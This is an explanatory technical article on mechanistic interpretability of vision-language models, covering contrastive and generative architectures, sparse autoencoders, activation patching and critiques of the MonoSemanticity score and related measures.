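# Mechanistic interpretability of vision-language models: contrastive encoders and generative models compared

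## Contrastive encoders, generative models and the questions each raises

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. It examines which components carry a piece of information, what they do to it, and how they work together to produce the output. Most of its methods come from work on language models. Vision-language models, which process images together with text, share much of their internal structure with language models, and researchers have applied these methods to two kinds, contrastive encoders and generative models.

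A contrastive encoder turns an image into one vector and a text into another, and is trained to bring the two vectors close together when the text matches the image. OpenAI's CLIP and Google DeepMind's SigLIP are the usual examples. People use them to search image collections and to sort pictures into categories. A generative vision-language model, such as LLaVA, Qwen2-VL or Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, takes an image and a prompt and writes text. Many generative models use a contrastive encoder as their first stage, so researchers working on the two kinds of model often study the same component, either alone or as part of a larger model.

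In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) divide the field by model family (contrastive, generative and text-to-image), technique (adapted from language models or made for multimodal ones) and practical application. They conclude that methods for language models can be adapted to multimodal models with moderate changes, but that describing visual embeddings in human terms requires specialized methods.

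### A photograph in the encoder

The usual image encoder is a Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. Gemma 3's encoder, a version of SigLIP, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, so a photograph of a grey cat asleep on a red sofa becomes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Each patch consists of 588 colour values (14 × 14 × 3). A learned linear map turns these values into a vector of the encoder's working width, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position.

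The patch vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, MSA is multi-head self-attention and MLP is a small two-layer network. The plus signs are the important part for interpretability, because they show that each step adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper is about language models, but the Vision Transformer's equations have the same additive form. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer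 cancels it.

An attention head moves information between positions. The head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the vector $x_j$ at each position. It compares positions pairwise to get weights $A_{ij}$, mixes the values into $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$. This lets a patch on the cat's ear receive information from a patch on its tail. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so researchers can treat each head as a separate part. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and writes the result back to the stream.

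After the last layer, the encoder has to reduce thousands of vectors to one. The original Vision Transformer uses an extra vector, the class token, which passes through the layers alongside the patch vectors but doesn't represent any patch. Attention heads write information from the patches into it, and its final state represents the image. Some encoders instead use a small attention layer over all positions. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), then applies a linear projection to map the image vector into a space shared with text. For captions, it projects the text encoder's vector at the end-of-text marker into the same space. CLIP scales both vectors to length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

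### Two contrastive losses

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings of an image with a text, over a billion at that size, and only $N$ of them are real. With $x_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ for the vector of its caption, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

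The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The learned factor $t$ magnifies the differences between cosines, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. At that cap, a caption whose cosine with the cat photograph is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the probability, since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. Small differences in angle can therefore greatly change the model's probabilities. The loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding the same constant to every cosine in the batch does not change it.

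SigLIP drops the comparison across the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each of the $N^2$ pairings as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sigmoid}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for any other, and $b$ is a learned offset. (The sign of $b$ follows the algorithm in their paper; the equation there has it reversed.) Training starts with $t = 10$ and $b = -10$, so a pair whose embeddings are at right angles begins with a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 32,768 for a batch of 32,768. A SigLIP score has a fixed zero point, which a CLIP score lacks. The model classifies a pair as a match when the cosine exceeds $-b/t$, whatever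 else the batch contains. Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss did better than softmax in batches below about 16,000, and that the gap closed as batches grew.

The two encoders work alike for classification. The user embeds the texts "a cat", "a dog" and "a sofa", compares each with the image vector and picks the one with the highest score. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that the usual practice at this stage is to apply a softmax over the candidate classes with SigLIP too.

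### The same photograph in a generative model

Radford and colleagues first tried to train their model to write captions but gave up because it was too slow. A transformer that predicted the caption word by word took three times as long to learn to recognise standard object categories as a simpler baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. The contrastive loss was four times as efficient as that baseline. A generative vision-language model avoids this slow training by starting with an image encoder and a language model that are already trained, then training a link between them.

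A connector links the image encoder to the language model. In the notation of *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), the encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{T_v}$, and the connector maps each one to a visual token $p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$, a vector of the same width as the language model's word embeddings. The visual tokens and the embedded words of the prompt enter the language model as one sequence, $[p_1, \dots, p_{T_v}, e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}]$, and every layer processes both in the same way. The connector can be as simple as a single linear layer, as in *PaliGemma* (2024), an earlier Google model.

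Gemma 3 processes the cat photograph with an encoder of about 417 million parameters. The model then averages the 64 by 64 grid down to 16 by 16 and passes the resulting 256 vectors through a linear projection, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each visual token therefore summarises a block of 16 patches, 56 by 56 pixels, which may well contain both the cat's ear and a piece of sofa. None of the 256 is the pooled vector that the contrastive loss trained to match a caption. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces circuits in the 4-billion-parameter version, reports that the model's backbone has 34 layers and a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide.

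Tracing information through the backbone requires knowing which tokens can attend to which. In Gemma 3, text tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, while image tokens attend to each other in both directions. When the image comes before the question, the image tokens are therefore the same whatever the question. In PaliGemma, image tokens can also attend to the prompt, so they may change with the task. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) also reports that five out of every six layers can attend back only 1,024 tokens. The whole image is within that range for a short question, but after a long conversation only every sixth layer can still attend to it directly.

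At the last position the backbone turns its final vector into a score for each entry in its vocabulary, 262,000 of them in Gemma 3, and a softmax makes those scores into probabilities for the next word. The standard training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{img}})$$

where the sum runs over the words of the caption or answer, $y_{<t}$ is all the text before word $t$, and $x_{\text{img}}$ is the image. Gemma 3's pre-training uses a variant, distillation, in which the target is a larger model's probabilities for the next word instead of the one word that actually followed. In both versions the loss applies to words. The visual tokens have no right answer of their own to match.

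Models also differ in which parts this training changes. The Gemma Team fine-tuned the SigLIP encoder on visual-assistant data beforehand and then kept it frozen. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) contrasts Gemma 3 with InternVL3, whose encoder changed during joint training with the language model. Results about a published SigLIP encoder are therefore a reasonable but inexact guide to what Gemma 3's backbone receives, and a weaker guide for jointly trained models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 3's successor, which uses 16-pixel patches and a variable number of visual tokens, and has one version without a vision encoder.

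### Features and superposition

A model's architecture does not explain what its activations mean, so researchers interpret them in terms of features. A feature, the field's basic unit, is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input, such as "fur" or "red". If features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ have directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ and are present to degrees $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $a_1W_1 + a_2W_2 + \dots$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns only how features combine into activations, and the network's computation of "fur" from pixels can still be nonlinear.

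The definition of a feature is less settled. "Toy Models of Superposition" discusses three options. The first, any function of the input, seems too loose. The second, a property that humans understand, would rule out anything a network has discovered and people have not. The paper favors the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but notes that this definition is slightly circular.

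Features would be easiest to study if each one corresponded to a single neuron. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. There is even less reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to have its own meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

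Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. It is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Features stored along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other to some extent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a model to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

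The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, each neighbour appears active at about 0.31, while the two far directions read −0.81. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the negative readings, and a small threshold can remove the 0.31. This method fails when several features are active at once and their interference adds up, but that seldom happens if each feature is rare. The authors called it very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks. Four years later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents superposition as a hypothesis, supported by the finding that many learned directions are much closer to monosemantic (responding to one concept only) than neurons are.

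### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, a second network can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d c + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

The encoder, $W_e$ and $b_e$, produces a code $c$ with more entries than $x$ has dimensions. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that code, and each column of $W_d$ is one direction in the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $c$, which pushes most of them to zero. Raising $\alpha$ leaves fewer directions active and makes the reconstruction worse. Training uses no labels. For a patch on the cat's ear, the trained encoder might produce a code with three large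 entries. A researcher would then look at other images that activate the same entries and try to name each entry.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used an SAE whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights and has no offset. They had GPT-4 describe each direction from example texts, then predict from the description where else the direction would be active. On average, the SAE directions scored higher than neurons or directions from standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer. Individual scores varied widely. The first five directions in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be perfect prediction, so an SAE direction is only a candidate feature until someone tests it. Vision researchers have since developed their own measures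 of monosemanticity. A variant of the SAE, the transcoder, learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

### Ablation, patching and what counts as a cause

If a probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors from a middle layer, detects cats with high accuracy, then that layer contains information about cats, but the model may not use it. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) makes this distinction between observational and interventional methods. A probe's accuracy is correlational evidence, as is the list of images that most activate an SAE direction. To get causal evidence, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes.

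Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and lets the run continue. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a direction that was active on apostrophes from the residual stream, the model's prediction of the token "s" weakened most, as expected if the direction helps to write "let's". Ablation's weakness is that it removes everything the activation carried at once, and zero has no special meaning in the model.

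Patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that starts with two inputs that differ in one respect. Researchers run the model on the first input and save its activations. They then run it on the second input with one activation replaced by the saved one, and measure how far the output moves towards that of the first run, repeating this for every component of interest. The paper's example swaps "The Louvre is in" for "The Colosseum is in", which keeps the grammar and changes the landmark. Suitable pairs of photographs are harder to find, because two pictures seldom differ in exactly one fact.

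The direction of the swap also matters, as a toy circuit adapted from their paper shows. Part A carries "there is a cat" from the image, part B carries "the question is about an animal" from the text, and part C raises the word "cat" only if it receives both. The clean run uses a cat photograph and the question "Which animal is this?", while the corrupted run uses an empty sofa and a question about colour. Copying any one of the three parts from the corrupted run into the clean one breaks the answer, so all three are necessary. In the other direction, copying only A or only B from the clean run into the corrupted one doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still missing, but copying only C does.

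In a circuit where either input is enough, A still carries information about the cat from the image, while B carries it from a caption in the prompt. Corrupting A alone now has no effect, so a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the model has no visual route. Restoring A in a run that lacks both cat and caption reveals the route. Real language models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70% of the effect of a removed component. They also warn that a patching result applies only to the kind of inputs tested.

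Computation is a practical limit on patching. Each patched component needs its own run of the model, so covering every visual token at every layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would take 8,704 runs for one pair of images. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes attribution patching, an approximation that takes less computation. The same overview patches one MLP at a time in a Vision Transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms, and tracks the scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain".

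### One vector against many positions

The encoder turns the cat photograph into one vector. Training put captions in the same space, so researchers can use text to describe what the vector contains. They can embed any phrase, such as "a sleeping animal", and take its dot product with the vector to get a score. Because the residual stream is a sum and the final projection is linear, this score can also be split, apart from normalisation, into contributions from each component that wrote to the pooled vector. Research on contrastive encoders therefore concentrates on what the directions in that vector mean, which heads and patches contributed them, and whether an image and a text that land close together do so because of the same concept.

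A generative model instead takes in the photograph at 256 positions and outputs its answer at a different position, 34 layers later, as a distribution over words. Attention heads have to move information from the image positions to the answer position, and researchers want to know in which layers and by what route. Because the training loss was not computed on the visual tokens, it is also an open question whether their vectors in the middle of the backbone resemble any words. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so explaining why it wrote "cat" is not enough to explain why it later wrote "asleep".

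A generative model can produce a fluent and correct sentence about an image without using the image. Given "The cat is asleep on the", a language model might well offer "sofa" with no photograph. This problem does not arise with a contrastive encoder, which needs the image to produce an image vector. When a generative model's sentence is wrong, the encoder may have failed to capture the detail, or the backbone may have received it and not used it. The output looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internals.

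## What makes a visual feature monosemantic

A monosemantic feature responds to only one concept, but images of that concept can look nothing alike. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) described a neuron in CLIP that responded to photographs of spiders, Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and images of the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues identified what a neuron responded to by searching a dataset for the images that activated it most and by adjusting the pixels of artificial images to maximize its activation. Another neuron responded most strongly to pictures of Donald Trump and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Written words also affected CLIP's classifications. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

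Most neurons are harder to name. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) shows one in CLIP that responds to objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. Superposition and the architecture are both likely reasons. Goh and colleagues studied a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, in which a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Researchers have since mostly studied the residual stream of Vision Transformers, which has no such natural units, so they look for monosemantic features among SAE directions instead.

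### Keeping only the strongest entries

The basic SAE gets its sparsity from a penalty on the total size of the code. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, recall two known drawbacks of this penalty. It shrinks the entries that should stay active, and it leaves some entries "dead", meaning that they never activate. A TopK SAE uses a fixed limit instead. For each input it keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

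$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

A fixed limit gives a cluttered living room and an empty sky the same number of active entries. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to a whole batch, so $n$ images share $n \times k$ active entries. Suppose $k$ is 2, the living room produces activations of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the sky produces 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the room and 2 and 0.5 for the sky. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which are 5, 4 and 3 for the room and 2 for the sky. After training, a fixed threshold for each entry replaces the batch rule, so the code for one image no longer depends on the others.

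A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the reconstruction loss. It puts the entries in a fixed order and requires several nested groups to reconstruct the activation on their own:

$$\mathcal{R}(v) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert v - \hat{v}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{v}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ entries. With 1,024 entries, the groups that Pach and colleagues used would contain the first 64, 192, 448 and all 1,024. Since the first 64 have to produce a passable reconstruction alone, they should learn broad properties and leave the details to later entries. Pach and colleagues tested this on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs arranged by biological classification. For each entry, they took the 16 images that activated it most and found the most specific biological group shared by each pair. The average depth of these shared groups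 in the classification was 3.3 and 2.9 for the two earliest groups of entries and 4.1 for the last. Later entries therefore tend to be more specific, as expected, but the trend is weak.

### The MonoSemanticity score

Looking at the top images for thousands of entries takes too long, and people may disagree about what they see. Pach and colleagues therefore proposed a number, the MonoSemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate an entry resemble each other. They compute it in four steps:

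1. A separate image encoder $E$ turns each of $N$ images into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors gives the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$. The main experiments use DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.
2. The entry's activations $a_n$ are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with $\tilde{a}_n = (a_n - \min a)/(\max a - \min a)$.
3. Each pair of images gets a weight, $\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m$, which is high only if both images activate the entry strongly.
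4. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m}$$

Take four photographs: a grey cat, a tabby cat, a sofa and a truck. Suppose that the two cats have a similarity of 0.8, the grey cat and the sofa 0.2, the tabby and the sofa 0.1, the sofa and the truck 0.1, and either cat and the truck 0. An entry has activations of 4.0, 3.2, 0.4 and 0 on the four images, which rescale to 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The pair of cats gets a weight of 0.80, the grey cat and the sofa 0.10, the tabby and the sofa 0.08, and every pair with the truck 0. The score is

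$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.8 + 0.10 \times 0.2 + 0.08 \times 0.1}{0.80 + 0.10 + 0.08} = \frac{0.668}{0.98} \approx 0.68$$

Another entry might respond to the grey cat and the truck, with rescaled activations of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0.8. Its score drops to 0.08 because most of the weight falls on that pair, which has no similarity.

The score depends heavily on the denominator. The formula in a preprint of the same paper divides by the number of ordered pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of by the sum of the weights. With that formula, the cat entry would score 0.11, and adding 996 images that don't activate it would lower its score to about 0.0000013, although it would still respond to cats and almost nothing else. The published formula would still give 0.68. Both versions of the paper report the same scores, some as high as 1.00. The preprint's formula could produce a 1.00 only if every image in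 the dataset activated the entry fully and all of them looked alike, so Pach and colleagues almost certainly used the published formula throughout.

### Top scores and typical scores

Pach and colleagues trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on activations from a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, run on ImageNet images at 336 by 336 pixels. The activations came from five places: the class token after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and the final projected vector. The SAEs had 1 to 64 times as many entries as the activation has dimensions, a ratio called the expansion factor, and kept an average of 20 active per image. The code that Pach and colleagues released computes the scores on ImageNet's validation images, which the SAEs did not see in training.

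No raw coordinate at any of the five places scored above 0.01. The best SAE entries scored far higher, even at an expansion factor of 1, where the best BatchTopK entries reached 0.57 to 0.73 and the best Matryoshka entries 0.82 to 0.86. The extra width of an SAE therefore can't be the whole reason for the gain. At an expansion factor of 64, the best entry scored 1.00 at all five places. The averages, which the preprint gives in an appendix, are much lower. These are the figures for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final projected vector:

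| | Raw coordinates | ×1 | ×4 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average score | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The highest score keeps rising with width, while the average peaks at ×4 and then falls. Wider SAEs contain more high-scoring entries, but also many more low-scoring ones. At layer 11, in the middle of the encoder, the average was only 0.03 to 0.06 at every width.

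The perfect scores also call for caution. If only two images activate an entry, its score is the similarity of those two images. An entry that responds to two near-duplicate photographs would therefore score close to 1.00 whether or not it represents a general concept. Very wide SAEs can contain more of these entries, which may explain why the top score reaches 1.00 everywhere at ×64.

Stricter sparsity raises monosemanticity scores but makes the reconstruction less accurate. When Pach and colleagues allowed only one active entry per image, the average score was 0.37, but the reconstruction captured just 31% of the variance in the activations. With 20 active entries, the setting they chose, the average score was 0.16 and the reconstruction captured 67%. With 50, the score was 0.07 and the reconstruction captured 75%. An SAE with highly monosemantic entries may therefore leave out much of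 what the encoder represents.

SAEs also improve on raw coordinates in encoders other than CLIP. In SigLIP, the best score in the last layer rose from 0.01 to 0.83 with a Matryoshka SAE of the same width, and to 0.88 with one four times as wide. In WebSSL, an encoder trained without text, the best score rose from 0.01 to 0.79 and 0.92, respectively. An encoder evidently does not need training on captions to have visual features that an SAE can separate.

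### Do people agree with the score?

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues recruited 71 people on Mechanical Turk. Each of 1,000 questions showed two grids of 16 images, the top images for two neurons or SAE entries. Participants chose the grid whose images looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Three people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

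The majority chose the higher-scoring grid in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6%, little better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 or more. The preprint's main text gives lower figures, 79.0% overall and a range from 55.7% to 93.5%. The score is therefore good at distinguishing a very uniform set of images from a very mixed one, but it is a weak guide to which of two entries with similar scores is cleaner. A difference of a few hundredths between two SAEs also means little for any individual entry.

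The participants judged only the strongest activations. If an entry responded strongly to koalas and weakly to a hundred other things, its top 16 images would all show koalas. The question also asked how the images looked, so the study tests whether people's judgements of visual similarity match the comparison encoder's output. It doesn't test the broader question of whether the images share a concept. The Spider-Man neuron, for example, responds to both a photograph of a spider and a picture of the printed word "spider". DINOv2 would probably place these images far apart, so the neuron could get a low score even though people would recognise the shared concept at once.

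### The choice of comparison encoder

The scores depend heavily on the encoder that measures similarity. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the average for raw coordinates in CLIP's final vector rose from 0.01 to 0.48, because that model gives even unrelated images fairly high cosines. A Matryoshka SAE of the same width averaged 0.59. The SAE entries still scored higher than raw coordinates, though by a smaller margin, and the user study gave nearly the same agreement with either encoder. The direction of the result therefore seems robust, but interpreting a score of 0.6 requires knowing which encoder measured similarity. A SigLIP model tested with the same CLIP encoder gave almost identical averages in its last layer, 0.48 for raw coordinates and 0.61 with an SAE. In its middle layers, the SAE raised the average only from 0.48 to between 0.50 and 0.54.

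Another problem is that the raw coordinates' scores hardly vary. With DINOv2, the average was 0.0135 at each of the five places in CLIP, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. One would expect more variation if some coordinates were a little cleaner than others. The rescaling step offers a simpler explanation. A raw coordinate is either positive or negative on nearly every image, so an activation near zero becomes about 0.5 after rescaling. A pair of images with such activations has a weight of about 0.25, while a pair of top images has a weight close to 1. The 50,000 validation images make about 1.25 billion pairs, and only 120 of these are pairs of the 16 top images. The top images therefore have almost no effect on the score, which is close to the average similarity of any two images in the dataset.

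*Sparse CLIP*, a 2026 paper discussed below, supports this reading. It reports an ImageNet baseline of 0.485 on a related measure that also uses a CLIP encoder, almost the same as the 0.48 for raw coordinates. An SAE entry avoids the problem because it is exactly zero on most images, so those images drop out of the average. Some of the gap between 0.01 and 0.82 therefore reflects how many images activate a unit, regardless of what its strongest images have in common.

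Pach and colleagues weight all the images instead of taking a fixed number from the top because some neurons are much more specialised than others, so no single cut-off suits them all. Their user study is also a partial answer, because it included raw coordinates, showed people only the top images and involved no rescaling. But they report the agreement for all pairs together, so the study doesn't show how raw coordinates compared with SAE entries. A fairer comparison would set all but the strongest activations of each raw coordinate to zero before computing the score.

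### Other measures, and whether the feature is used

Class labels offer a way to test whether a feature is monosemantic without a comparison encoder. Jacquier and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 entries on CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a Vision Transformer trained on labelled images. For each entry, they found the ImageNet class that activated it most often, then measured what share of its activating images belonged to that class. With 32 active entries per image, the average share was 22% for CLIP and 29% for SigLIP 2. When they gave strong activations more weight, the shares rose to 29% and 36%. A typical entry responds to images from many classes, although its strongest responses are more concentrated in one class. A low share doesn't prove that an entry is polysemantic, since a feature for "fur" or "stripes" should respond to many kinds of animal.

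The same paper shows that changing the standard training objective can raise MonoSemanticity scores. A TopK SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation with a limited number of entries, and nothing in that objective directly rewards selective entries. *MonoLoss* (2026) makes a similar point about SAE objectives in general, which promote monosemanticity only indirectly. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on entries that were active for an image but not strong enough to be among the top $k$. For CLIP on ImageNet with 64 active entries, the average score rose from 0.464 to 0.505 and reconstruction quality stayed the same. For the Vision Transformer with 32 active entries, the score rose from 0.346 to 0.474.

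None of these measures tests whether the model uses a feature, so even a highly monosemantic entry may play no causal role. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that when they changed individual entries in LLaVA's CLIP encoder, some entries with a recognisable concept had no clear effect, and a golden retriever entry could produce any dog-related output. They suggest that the language model may make coarser distinctions than the encoder.

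### Features of a patch and features of the whole image

Two features can both be correctly labeled "dog" but respond to different evidence. One may respond to a patch of fur, wherever it appears, while the other depends on evidence from the whole animal. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) calls this difference information scope. The MonoSemanticity score can't detect this difference because it assigns one activation to each image and ignores where in the image the activation occurred.

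In large Vision Transformers, a few patch vectors, often in empty background areas, become much longer than the rest. Earlier research had found that these outlier vectors lose information about their own patch and carry information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues tested how firmly the outliers are tied to their place by enlarging each image slightly and taking two crops from it, one shifted by a single patch to the right and down. The crops share almost all their patches, with identical pixels, and differ only in the position of those patches within the crop and in the strip along the edges. Even so, the outlier vectors moved to different places.

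The Contextual Dependency Score applies the same test to SAE entries. For entry $j$, the researchers take the five images that activate it most, make two crops of each and record where in the shared area the entry is active. They rescale each activation map so that it sums to one and compute the earth mover's distance, the least total distance over which activation must move to turn one map into the other. The score is the average over the five images, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid:

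$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,(p-1)\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

On a grid of $p = 16$ patches per side, the shared area has a diagonal of about 21 patches. An entry that stays on the cat's ear in both crops has a distance of 0. If the entry's activation instead moves six columns and eight rows, the distance is 10 patches and the image contributes about 0.47 to the average.

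Ro and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on patch vectors from the last layer of three CLIP models. Most entries had low scores, but separate peaks at high scores suggest distinct groups more than a gradual spread. The researchers then removed one group at a time from CLIP's patch vectors and trained simple classifiers on what remained to classify images, mark out objects and estimate depth. The low-scoring entries mainly carried fine spatial detail, while the high-scoring ones carried the layout of the scene and other information about the whole image.

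The removal tests are important because the score measures only instability, so an entry that jumped about at random would also score high without summarising anything. The result also affects how to read the heat maps that researchers use to illustrate features. If an entry for "beach" is most active on a blank patch of sky, the encoder may have stored information about the whole scene there.

### Training for sparsity from the start

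An SAE is fitted to an already trained model, and its reconstruction is always imperfect. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the encoder itself to produce sparse output. It adds a ReLU after CLIP's final projection, which makes every coordinate zero or positive, and greatly increases the number of coordinates. The contrastive loss stays the same, and there is no decoder.

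The contrastive loss helps explain why a ReLU leads to sparse vectors here, because it pushes down the cosine between an image and a wrong caption. The ReLU prevents negative coordinates, so the lowest possible cosine is zero, and two vectors reach it only when no coordinate is active in both. The model can therefore separate mismatched pairs by using different coordinates for different content, which requires many coordinates with few active at a time. Qin and colleagues point to a more formal result, that contrastive learning with non-negative vectors is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method for splitting data into additive parts.

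Their small-scale tests, on 15 million image-text pairs, showed that both changes are necessary. The ReLU alone reduced accuracy, and extra coordinates alone did not help. Forcing sparsity with a penalty or a TopK rule worked worse than the ReLU, probably because these methods cut the number of active coordinates at the start of training, before the model had learned much. Lowering the cap on $t$, the factor that multiplies the cosines in CLIP's loss, also left fewer coordinates active, though the researchers cannot fully explain why. A cap of 20 clearly hurt accuracy.

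They then trained two large models, with caps of 50 and 40, on 2.2 billion pairs. The image vector has 55,296 coordinates, 72 times as many as in the ordinary version. The table compares them with a dense model of the same type. All the figures after the share of active coordinates are percentages of correct answers. For retrieval, an answer is correct if the right image or caption came first in a search of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

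| | Dense | Sparse, cap 50 | Sparse, cap 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six general image sets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Average of six fine-grained sets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

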